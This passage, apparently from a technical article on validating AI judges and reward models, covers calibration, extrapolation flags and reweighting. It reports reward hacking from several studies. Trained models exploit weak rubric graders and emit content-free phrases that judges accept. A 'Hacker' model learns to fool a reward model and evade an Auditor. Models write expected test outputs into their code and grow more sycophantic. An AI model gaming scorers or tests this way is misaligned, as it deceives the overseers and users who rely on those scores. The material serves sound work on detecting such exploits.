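| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The penalty in the last column uses the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more steeply than KL does. The figures are for the best penalty strength, which a team could find only by measuring the true reward.

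Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With both gains in standard deviations and r as the correlation under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

For best-of-n without ties, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy is normally distributed with r = 0.9, then at n = 10 the proxy gain is 1.54 and χ² is 4.26, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71. The guarantee is strongest near n = 10 and gone by n = 60. This is a worst-case bound, and in practice selection often works for longer. However, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives an example in which the shortfall from the best policy grows with the square root of n.

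### Rubric-based rewards

Many developers now train on rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt and graded by a language model. The score is usually a weighted average, so meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose the right diagnosis is worth 3 points and seven minor items are worth 1 each. A reply with the wrong diagnosis and all seven minor items gets 7 out of 10, while one with the right diagnosis and three minor items gets 6.

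Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B ticking the boxes. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies on the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its grader and counted those that all three panel members rejected:

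| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The model trained with the weak grader saw its training score rise sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports this rise and decay for rubric rewards on tasks unlike those in training.

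The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. This fits the model in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and describes hacking as growth in the bias.

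Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In each of the four runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never gave a reason to stop training.

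Using a stronger grader did not fully solve the problem. Judges who used the rubrics still preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. If the team had used only rubric-based labels as its reference, it would not have noticed the problem.

### Plotting score and label against selection strength

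These experiments suggest a check that any team can run:

1. Choose several strengths of selection, such as n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For a chatbot in training, use saved versions from different stages.
2. At each strength, run the selection on random prompts and label a random sample of the winners.
3. Plot the average raw score, the average calibrated prediction and the average label. Use distance on the horizontal axis for one method, or the proxy score when comparing methods.

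The raw score and the label will separate almost immediately because of regression to the mean, so the more useful comparison is between the prediction and the label. Their difference at a given selection strength is the average residual, and once it moves away from zero by more than the noise, claims about the label's level are no longer safe. The label may keep rising for some time after that, and stronger selection still helps until it stops. The raw score is still useful in the plot because an isotonic calibration can look stable while the scores rise far past the labelled range. Binned residuals at each strength will show whether the error comes from the highest scores.

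A team can draw part of the curve without labelling winners separately. It labels a random pool of replies and estimates the best-of-n result by weighting each label by n × uⁿ⁻¹, the winner's density from before. But most of the weight then falls on a few high scorers, so a pool of M labels is only about as informative as 2M/n labelled winners. At n = 100, for example, 1,000 labels are about as informative as 20 labelled winners. Labelling more high-scoring replies than random sampling would select reduces this loss.

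If the labels cover only weak selection, you can't tell from the plot where quality peaks. For example, two curves of the form that Gao and colleagues fitted, with quality in standard deviations, could have α = 1 and β = 0.25, and α = 0.85 and β = 0.1. Up to n = 10 they differ by at most 0.04, which is less than the standard error of about 0.10 that 100 labels would give. But the first curve peaks near n = 150, and the second at almost 200 million. Gao and colleagues could extrapolate to n = 60,000 because they already had data up to n = 1,000.

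Rare errors are even harder to predict because they don't follow a smooth curve. If the team with the 10-point phrase labels 100 winners at n = 10, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case the score will look perfect. A reassuring best-of-n curve doesn't carry over to training either. Best-of-n can only pick replies that the source already writes occasionally, while training can lead to replies that the source would practically never have written, including ones that fool the scorer.

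## Extrapolation flags: outputs outside the range already checked

An extrapolation flag marks outputs that lie where the calibration had few or no labelled examples, judging by their scores, by features of the reply, or by how much several scorers disagree. A team that selects strongly for high judge scores will eventually see outputs that score higher than any it has labelled. It can detect these without new labels by comparing their scores with those of the labelled outputs. A flagged output may be fine, but the calibration is untested or barely tested on outputs like it.

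### Flags on the score

The simplest flag is the out-of-range share. Landesberg and Narayan define it as the share of a new source's outputs that score below the lowest or above the highest score in the calibration sample. Suppose the calibration sample is chatbot A's labelled replies, which scored between 3 and 9. If 8 percent of a new chatbot's replies score above 9 and none score below 3, the share is 8 percent.

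Some replies will fall outside the checked range even when nothing has changed. With m labelled replies and few ties, a new reply from the same source is equally likely to rank in any of m + 1 positions, and the first and last of these are outside the range. The expected share of replies outside the range is therefore 2/(m + 1), which is 9.5 percent for 20 labels, 3.9 percent for 50 and 0.8 percent for 250.

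The range depends on only two labelled replies, the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring, so one odd reply that scored 0 would make every low score count as covered. The team should therefore also count the labelled outputs within half a point of each new output's score, and flag the new output if there are fewer than, say, 25. (If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, an average of 25 has a standard error of 0.05.) A cruder check compares a new source's scores with the deciles of the calibration sample. If 30 percent of the new source's outputs fall in the lowest tenth of A's scores, it relies on the labels there three times as heavily as A did.

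The remaining score flag is how flat the calibration is at its edges, measured by its slope over the lowest and highest tenths of the labelled scores. Landesberg and Narayan use this flag together with the out-of-range share, but their way of doing so is hard to defend.

### How far the uncovered share can move the mean

Write η for the out-of-range share. The average residual splits into two parts:

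average residual = (1 − η) × average inside the range + η × average outside it.

If labels and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, every residual lies between -1 and 1. So if the average residual inside the checked range is zero, the error in the mean is at most η.

Landesberg and Narayan set the default limit for η at 5 percent, which allows a bias of up to 0.05. They chose their defaults for evaluations that try to detect differences of about 0.02, so a source can pass the check with a bias two and a half times that size.

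The bound gets a little tighter once the edge prediction is known. Suppose isotonic regression predicts 0.90 at the top of the range and everywhere above it. The true average above the range is between 0 and 1, so the residual is between −0.90 and +0.10. With η at 5 percent, the calibrated mean is therefore at most 0.045 too high or 0.005 too low. The possible overestimate of 0.045 still exceeds the target of 0.02. A 2 percent limit on η would match the target, but the team would need about 99 labels before even an unchanged source could be expected to meet that limit.

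The worst case occurs only if every out-of-range reply is worthless. If out-of-range replies made up 5 percent of the total and were 0.30 worse than predicted, which is already very bad, they would bias the mean by 0.015.

The assumption of no bias inside the range is a much bigger problem. Chatbot B's scores could all lie inside A's range, making both η and the bound zero, while B's true average residual is −0.12. A low out-of-range share limits only the error that comes from out-of-range scores.

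### Why a rising edge is a poor excuse

Landesberg and Narayan's procedure blocks a level claim for a high out-of-range share only if the calibration curve is also roughly flat at its edges. A source with 30 percent of its scores outside the range would therefore pass if the curve was still rising where the labels end.

Isotonic regression predicts a constant beyond the last label, however steep the curve was before it. Suppose the last label is at a score of 9, and quality rises by 0.10 per point up to there and keeps rising at that rate. The prediction for a reply that scores 10 is then 0.10 too low. If quality had levelled off before 9 and stayed level, the prediction would be right. A flat edge is presumably taken to mean that the score has stopped carrying information, but it leads to errors only if the trend reverses, whereas a rising edge also leads to errors if the trend continues.

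A rising edge can also be pure noise. The top value of an isotonic fit is the largest of several averages: the last label alone, the last two labels, the last three, and so on. If true quality is 0.70 at every score but the highest-scoring labelled reply happens to get a label of 0.95, the curve ends at 0.95 or higher and looks steep. Every out-of-range reply then gets that inflated prediction, and because the curve looks steep, the source is exempt from the check that might have caught the error.

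It would be safer to use a stricter rule that bases the flag on the out-of-range share alone. In their discussion of limitations, Landesberg and Narayan note that the calibration flattens outside the labelled range and that the data then don't determine the level. They make no exception for rising edges.

### Refusing the level and keeping the ranking

When a source fails the check, Landesberg and Narayan set a status called REFUSE-LEVEL. The evaluation report greys out the estimated mean, shows the out-of-range share and edge slopes, and recommends labelling outputs that have the uncovered scores. It still gives bounds on the level and a ranking with conservative intervals.

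Suppose 92 percent of a new chatbot's replies are in range, with an average predicted quality of 0.75. They contribute 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69 to mean quality. The other 8 percent contribute between 0 and 0.08, so the mean lies between 0.69 and 0.77, before sampling error and again assuming no bias inside the range. A team can raise the lower bound by assuming that quality never falls as the score rises. If the prediction at the top of the range is 0.90, the other 8 percent must contribute at least 0.072, and the lower bound becomes 0.762. But heavy selection on the score tends to break this assumption.

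Labels aimed at the gap are a bargain here. If the team labels 25 random replies from the uncovered 8 percent, their average has a standard error of about 0.05, which adds only 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 to the standard error of the mean. An interval 0.08 wide shrinks to roughly ±0.008. (These labels don't test anything inside the range.)

The same bounds determine whether the ranking holds. Suppose chatbot A's mean is 0.70 and a rival's in-range replies average 0.80. If 10 percent of the rival's replies are out of range, its mean is between 0.72 and 0.82, which is higher than A's regardless of how good those replies are. But if 20 percent are out of range, its mean is between 0.64 and 0.84, so it could rank above or below A. Two chatbots that both score mostly above the range get nearly the same calibrated mean, so the calibration can't rank them.

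A difference in bias between two sources can reverse their order even when every score is within the checked range, as it did for A and B. If the absolute scores can't be trusted, the ranking of two sources is therefore safe to use only if the gap between their scores is larger than any plausible difference in their biases.

### Flags on the input

A new kind of reply can get a score in the usual range. To detect it, the team has to compare its features with those of replies already checked. These features could include length, number of headings, language or the share of the text that is code.

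Checking each feature's range separately misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes the correlations between features into account. For two features, with z₁ and z₂ as their distances from the labelled average in standard deviations and ρ as their correlation,

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose longer replies usually have more headings, with a correlation of ρ = 0.8. A reply that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.5, which is unremarkable. A reply that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in length but 1.5 below in headings has D² = 22.5. If the features are normally distributed, only 5 percent of ordinary replies exceed 6. In linear regression, leverage measures how far a point lies from the data used for the fit, and it equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1). With n = 250 labels, the second reply's leverage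 is 0.094, about eight times the average of 0.012.

The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed a stricter test for researchers who use a statistical model to answer "what if" questions. A new point counts as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the labelled points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A point is inside the hull if it exactly equals a weighted average of the labelled points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A computer can check this by linear programming without drawing the hull.

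The hull test works only with a handful of features. With 250 labels and 125 features spread symmetrically around their averages, even a reply that is average on every feature falls outside the hull half the time. Embeddings represent a text as hundreds or thousands of numbers, often more than the team has labels, and in that case almost every new reply falls outside. The hull can also cover gaps in the sample. If a team has labelled only very short and very long replies, a medium one falls inside the hull even though it resembles none of them.

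Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a method that handles hollow regions. They work on environmental maps, where researchers take soil or wildlife samples in some places and predict the rest of a continent. Their method has four steps:

1. Put every feature on the same scale, then multiply it by its importance in the prediction model.
2. Measure the distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
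3. Divide by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index. In their example, a nearest distance of 2.46 and an average of 2.29 give 1.07.
4. Compute the same index for the training points themselves and flag any new point above their 95th percentile. Everything below it is the "area of applicability", where the model's usual error should hold.

They chose the 95th percentile by running 972 simulations on a climate map of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. With that threshold, the average error inside the area differed from the model's cross-validation error by only 0.002. In one case with 50 sample points, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, compared with a cross-validation error of 0.08. The version they published in 2021 uses a different cutoff, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and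 75th percentiles, according to *waywiser* (2023), a software package that implements the method. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance, which distinguishes a new point with only one training point nearby from a new point with many.

To calculate the index for a training point, Meyer and Pebesma look for its nearest neighbour only in other cross-validation folds. When the samples are clustered, they keep each cluster in one fold. When they sampled 500 points in 50 clusters, ordinary cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, and leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. A chatbot team with several labelled replies to the same prompt should likewise measure each reply's distance only from replies to other prompts.

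The other difficulty is that if the calibration uses only the score, every other feature has zero importance, and the index measures only the distance to the nearest labelled score. For the index to flag differences in style, the team has to choose the importance weights some other way, for example by how well each feature predicts the existing residuals.

The method will probably work less well on judges than on maps. In the simulations, the climate variables completely determined the outcome, so missing coverage was almost the only source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the features predict poorly, and they note that a distant point can still be predicted well. The method would flag chatbot B if B's replies were longer than nearly anything in A's sample, but not if B merely sounded more confident and no feature measured that.

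### Disagreement among several scorers

A team can flag outputs on which several scorers disagree, instead of choosing features. With reward models, researchers usually train several versions from different random starting points and measure disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores.

*RewardUQ* (2026) offers a good way to compare such methods. It puts an interval around each reply's score, calls a verdict on two replies confident if their intervals don't overlap, and counts how many confident and unconfident verdicts are wrong. Suppose a reward model gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and the intervals overlap on 120 of those and on 180 of the pairs it gets right. Flagging the overlaps then catches 60 percent of the errors, but 180 of the 300 warnings are false alarms. Wider intervals would catch more errors but raise more false alarms, so a catch rate is useful only alongside the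 false alarm rate. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's size and starting point mattered most, and *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

Disagreement has a limit that better tuning can't remove. Write each scorer's score as

score = quality + shared error + own error.

The difference between two scorers' scores for the same reply reflects only their individual errors, because the reply's quality and any error they share cancel out. If every scorer overrates confident replies by 0.12, the spread among their scores won't show it, and adding more scorers with the same bias won't help.

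Researchers often save computation by training many small scoring heads on top of one language model, which makes shared errors likely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten heads on a single Gemma 2B model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. All ten heads use the same internal representation of the reply, so if that representation doesn't encode whether a claim is true, no head can recover that information.

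Comparing judges in Han and Kim's 2026 study exposed most of GPT-6 Luna's wrong conclusions, but not the one error that the two better judges shared. The weak and strong rubric graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied in 2026 also made the same kinds of mistakes. A model's consistency with itself is even weaker evidence than agreement between judges. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), which is about generating practice questions for a model, points out that a solver's uncertainty drops to zero when it always gives the same answer, whether the question is easy or just suits its biases. To address this, the paper compares three solvers that differ in their settings or architecture.

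Meyer and Pebesma tested a similar flag on their maps. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and compared the spread among its 500 trees with the true error. The spread and the error had quite different patterns across Europe, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the error. Trees trained on the same sample tend to agree outside its range because they all repeat the nearest values in that sample. This result comes from one kind of model on one simulated map, but it is a reason not to treat agreement as proof of coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) bases its method on the assumption that the error in a reward is bounded by a function of the scorers' and annotators' disagreement. Shared error would violate that assumption.

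### The MBPP code experiment

Landesberg and Narayan's second experiment shows how these flags would do on real data. They used 257 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. GPT-4o mini, the judge, estimated the probability that each solution would pass its unit tests, and the test results were the reference labels. The researchers fitted the calibration on solutions by GPT-4o with standard instructions ("base") and tested it on four other sources. The last column below is the pass rate minus the average residual, which gives the calibrated mean that the judge's scores must have produced:

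| Source | Pass rate | Average residual | Implied calibrated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (GPT-4o) | 87.4% | Supplied the calibration | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o, expert instructions | 87.2% | Passed the test | |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 87.4% | Passed the test | |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 0.874 |
| Unhelpful (deliberately buggy) | 56.0% | −0.280 | 0.840 |

For the unhelpful source, 31 percent of solutions scored below base's 10th percentile. A minimum-to-maximum check could easily have missed this, because a single base solution with a very low score is enough to extend the range to include all of them. Counting the labels in that low range would have revealed the problem. If the team had labelled 49 base solutions, the smallest number in the experiment, only about five would have been in the lowest tenth, and nearly a third of the unhelpful source's estimate would have depended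 on those five.

This shortage of labels, which Landesberg and Narayan blame for the failure, can't explain all of the bias. If the low-scoring 31 percent had caused all of it, their average residual would have been −0.280/0.31 = −0.90. The calibration would have had to predict a pass rate of at least 90 percent for the solutions the judge scored lowest, which is higher than base's overall pass rate, and nearly all of those solutions would have had to fail. Many buggy solutions with ordinary scores were probably overrated too. The density flag would have correctly warned of a problem, but labelling more of base's low-scoring solutions would not have removed the bias from those with ordinary scores.

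The failure of GPT-4o mini is harder to detect. Landesberg and Narayan attribute it to the model judging its own code, but their numbers also fit a judge that can barely tell working code from broken code. GPT-4o mini's implied calibrated mean equals base's pass rate, so the −0.065 is the difference between the two models' pass rates, and the judge's scores contained no sign that the smaller model's code was worse. Elsewhere in the paper, Landesberg and Narayan report a value of 0.05 for judging code correctness, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Having an equally weak judge from another company grade the same code would help separate the two explanations.

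The calibrated means put GPT-4o mini level with base when it was really 6.5 percentage points worse, and probably none of the flags would have caught this. The calibrated mean was unchanged, so there is no reason to expect many scores outside the range or in parts of it with few labels. The problems were the same, and short Python functions by two models from one company are unlikely to differ much in length or layout. A second judge might have disagreed, but only if it was much better than the first. The only warning available without extra work was in the set-up, where the same model name appeared as judge and as source, and a team can easily write a check for that. Keeping only the ranking would not have helped either, because the calibrated means showed the two models as tied.

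For the two sources that passed, calibration cut the typical error from 0.048 to 0.033 with 97 labels and to 0.019 with 244. This is weak evidence for the judge, because both sources' pass rates are within 0.2 percentage points of base's. A team that ignored the judge's scores and reported base's labelled pass rate for both sources would have had a typical error of about √(0.874 × 0.126/97) = 0.034 with 97 labels and 0.021 with 244, almost the same as with the calibrated judge.

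### Reweighting old logs

Coverage matters even more when a team tries to evaluate a new model without running it. If it has kept a log of base's replies and their scores, it can weight each logged reply by

weight = probability that the new model writes it / probability that base writes it

and average the calibrated scores with these weights. Replies typical of the new model count for more, so in theory the weighted average equals the new model's mean.

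The standard check is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If one of 100 replies carries half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4. In the Arena experiment, the effective sample size was below 1 percent of the log for every new source except the clone. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, which raised it to more than 80 percent for every source. The method still put only 47 percent of pairs of sources in the right order, slightly worse than chance, although they had expected the smoothing to fix it. Scoring newly generated replies put 92 to 94 percent of pairs in the right order.

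Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. Setting every weight to 1 would give a perfect 100 percent, but every new model would then receive base's mean. The smoothed weights were nearly that even. For the unhelpful chatbot, an effective sample size of 84.6 percent means that the weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. The weighted mean can differ from base's unweighted mean by at most 0.43 times the standard deviation of the calibrated scores, which can't exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference can be at most about 0.21. Landesberg and Narayan put the chatbot at about 0.48 and the others at about 0.75, a difference of 0.27, and the real difference was larger if 0.48 is the mean before correction. Weights that even therefore couldn't have given the right answer with any log of base's replies.

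The level estimates also looked fine. With the unhelpful chatbot excluded, their typical error was 0.025, compared with 0.022 for newly generated replies. The other sources all had means close to base's, so an estimate that barely moved from base was nearly right for each of them but useless for ranking them.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a different check, target-typicality coverage. The check measures how surprising each of base's logged replies is to the new model, averaged over the reply's tokens (word fragments). A reply counts as typical if it would fall among the least surprising 90 percent of the new model's own replies. Coverage is the share of base's logged replies that are typical, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against reweighting when it is below 70 percent.

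They also derive a lower limit on the standard error of a reweighted estimate:

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (0.9/√coverage) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest noise in the labels within the typical region, n is the number of logged replies, and χ² measures how differently the two models spread their replies within that region. The table compares the total inflation they report with the part that coverage alone accounts for:

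| Source | Coverage | Reported inflation | 0.9/√coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Parallel universe | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Premium | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

If σ were 0.20, the 4,961 logged replies would give a standard error of 0.003 without inflation and 0.07 with premium's inflation factor of 23.8, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.02. Low coverage at most doubles the error. The rest, a factor of roughly 12 to 47, comes from the mismatch within the typical region, and the source with the best coverage of the three has the worst inflation. Coverage below 70 percent is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but the exact percentage is a poor guide to how bad the estimate will be.

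Some of that mismatch may not be real. The clone used the same model and instructions as base, so its raw effective sample size should have been close to 100 percent and its coverage close to 90 percent. The actual figures were 26 and 80 percent, which suggests that the probabilities reported by the model's hosting service were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate this problem from poor coverage.

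In a simulation with exact probabilities, which removes the measurement problem, coverage fell from over 80 percent for 25-token replies to under 1 percent for 400-token replies when the two models differed by a medium or large amount. Each additional token gives the models another chance to diverge, so long replies from one look nothing like long replies from the other. As replies got longer, the error of the reweighted estimate grew by a factor of 20 to 50, while the error from scoring new replies stayed at about 0.01.

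## Inputs that score well and are bad

An extrapolation flag marks unfamiliar replies, so it can miss a worthless reply that looks familiar and scores 9 out of 10. An adversarial input is an output that gets a high proxy score despite its low target quality. A team can test for this by setting two cutoffs, such as a calibrated prediction above 0.80 and a reference label below 0.30, which means every adversarial input has a residual below −0.50. An input is adversarial only with respect to a particular proxy, since a blank reply that one judge marks as correct may get the lowest possible score from another.

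### Four kinds of adversarial input

- Overrated work is poor work that the proxy scores too kindly by accident. The unhelpful chatbot's replies belong here, because nobody had tuned them to please the judge.
- A learned exploit is an output that training has pushed towards the proxy's errors.
- A searched exploit comes from a person or program that tries many outputs on the proxy and keeps the ones that fool it.
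- A content-free control is an output with nothing in it, such as a blank reply, that a tester submits on purpose. It counts as an adversarial input only if the proxy scores it highly.

The same text can arise in more than one of these ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write a stock phrase that announces a solution and then stop, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept marking these answers correct. The researchers then submitted similar phrases to other judges as controls.

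A count of adversarial inputs means different things depending on where they came from. The share of overrated work in a random sample estimates how often users receive such work. If a program finds 500 exploits, then exploits exist and are easy to find, but users may never see one.

### Why ordinary residuals reveal so little

A random sample of ordinary replies can easily miss a rare exploit, such as the phrase that added 10 points to a judge's score. While the exploit is rare, it barely moves the average residual, so the calibration would correctly pass even a perfect audit. Selection or training can then make the exploit common. In the run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an answer that the model had rarely written became nearly its only answer.

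Ordinary residuals are more informative about overrated work, but a small group of bad outputs may barely change their average. If 5 percent of a new chatbot's replies have a residual of −0.60 and the rest average zero, the overall average is −0.03. With the standard deviation of 0.25 used before, an audit of 200 labels would miss that bias about 60 percent of the time. But the sample would contain about ten of the bad replies, so someone who read the replies with the lowest residuals would probably notice them.

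### Attacks on judges

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt and still came close to the top of three well-known automatic benchmarks. It won 86.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers crafted the answer without using the benchmarks' own questions. The AlpacaEval figure was already corrected for length, so removing one known bias did not protect the judge from others.

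Zhao and colleagues tested an easier task, in which the judge sees the question and the correct answer and only has to decide whether a response matches. They submitted ten responses without content, including punctuation marks and phrases that merely open an argument. The table gives the share that some of the judges accepted as correct on a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Judge | Average of the ten responses | Worst of the ten |
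|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained for grading) | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The last column matters more to a team that trains against the judge, because training will tend towards whatever scores best. The damage from a given rate depends on how often the model can solve the questions honestly. If the judge grades everything else correctly, a model that can solve half of the questions would score higher with Llama 3 70B as the judge by submitting the best empty response every time. With Claude 4 Sonnet, doing so would raise the score only on questions that the model solves less than about 4 percent of the time, but hard training problems can easily fall in that range.

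Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, as with the two Qwen models. Hiding the question from the judge, so that it only compared the response with the correct answer, helped a lot.

The researchers also trained their own judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were kept out of the training data. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers (0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

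### Attacks on reward models

A reward model computes many internal numbers for each reply and reduces them to a single score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether those numbers reveal exploits that the score doesn't show. They trained a language model, the "Hacker", to get high rewards from a fixed reward model by any means, and a small classifier, the "Auditor", to recognise the Hacker's replies from the internal numbers. The Hacker was also rewarded for escaping detection, so the two improved together.

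To test the Auditor, the researchers took 500 genuine replies and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85:

| Measure | Genuine replies | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The near-tie in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the replies. The other rows are more interesting, because they suggest that the reward model had information about the exploits that its final score left out. (A team can use this only if it has access to the reward model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.)

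The Auditor's accuracy is less clear than it looks in the table. The paper reports that, on coding tasks, the Auditor wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of genuine replies and missed 5.2 percent of exploits. A classifier with those error rates would score a random genuine reply better than a random exploit at least 89 percent of the time, but elsewhere the paper reports 84 percent. The two sets of figures must come from different replies, and the error rates probably describe the easier ones.

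Beigi and colleagues then trained chatbots with rewards reduced wherever the Auditor suspected an exploit. Here is how often Llama 3.1 8B gamed its coding tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program:

| Training | Share of solutions that gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on adversarial examples (Adv-RM) | 36.4% |
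| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 32.3% |
| Auditor reduces suspicious rewards | 18.4% |

Adv-RM, an adversarial training method that Bukharin and colleagues published in 2025, looks for replies on which several reward models disagree and retrains on them. A method by Beigi and colleagues did better, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. They attribute Adv-RM's weaker result to biases that all the reward models share, which disagreement can't reveal.

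Exploits also spread to other areas. When the Hacker trained only on coding tasks, its rate of sycophancy (dropping a correct answer because the user disagreed) rose from 36 to 59 percent. A team that checks for exploits only in the training tasks could miss this.

### Controls of known quality

A control gives the team a reference label for free, because the tester decides its quality before the proxy scores it. The procedure is:

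1. Write several kinds of bad control, such as blank replies, one stock sentence for every prompt, good replies attached to the wrong prompts, and confident wrong answers. Add some answers known to be right, because a judge that gives everything the lowest score would pass a test with only bad controls.
2. Have a person read them.
3. Score them in exactly the same way as the real outputs, with the same instructions and the same supporting material.
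4. Compare their scores with those of ordinary outputs. The blank and wrong ones should land at the bottom and the right ones near the top.
5. Report the failure rate separately for each kind of control, since an average can hide one that fools the judge most of the time.

If none of 60 blank replies gets a high score, the true failure rate for blank replies could still be as high as 5 percent. About 300 blank replies with no high scores would lower that limit to 1 percent. These controls take almost no effort to write, so there is little reason to use only 60.

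Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, show why the third step matters. Four small open-weight judges scored a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the judge's prompt included the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap more than doubled to 3.30.

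The larger gap is partly an artefact. The correct control was the benchmark's own answer, so a judge with that answer in its prompt only had to notice that two texts matched. More importantly, the judges rated the experiment's real answers without seeing the correct answer, but the researchers used ratings from the easier condition to set the ends of their quality scale.

Suppose a chatbot improves from 50 to 60 percent correct answers, and judges rate its answers as they rated the controls. Its average rating would rise by 0.16 points without the correct answer in the judges' prompt and by 0.33 with it. A team that tested its controls only with the correct answer in the prompt, but rated the chatbot without it, would see a rise of 0.16 and conclude that the chatbot had improved half as much as it had.

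Other material in the prompt can also shift ratings. In the same study, showing judges what other AI agents had said about the question changed their ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges. If the judge normally sees a conversation, the controls should include one.

### Why a person has to read the controls

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) reports that broken controls led him to a false discovery. He tested whether judges could tell right answers from wrong ones in Turkish, using DeepSeek to write both. One judge, GLM, had a "selection accuracy" of 64 percent in Turkish and 96 percent on an English benchmark.

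The 32-point gap appeared with 50 items and was still there with 500. GLM had probably seen little Turkish in training, which gave Ballı a plausible explanation. But when he ran a controlled experiment with Gemini as the writer, GLM's accuracy rose to 100 percent, which he took as evidence of an interaction between the writer and the judge.

Then he read the items. None of DeepSeek's wrong answers was usable. Of these, 81 percent were the beginning of a polite opening phrase, 12 percent repeated the right answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. A setting meant to limit the judges' verdicts to one letter had also cut off DeepSeek's answers after five tokens. With the setting fixed, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's items was 100 percent as well.

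The length of DeepSeek's Turkish answers was an earlier and simpler clue to the fault, although Ballı concludes that only reading exposed it. He already knew that the answers averaged about two words, compared with 45 for Gemini's, and had included this in his explanation, but nobody had looked at what the words were.

He recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of writer, language and instructions. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one in n items is

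1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

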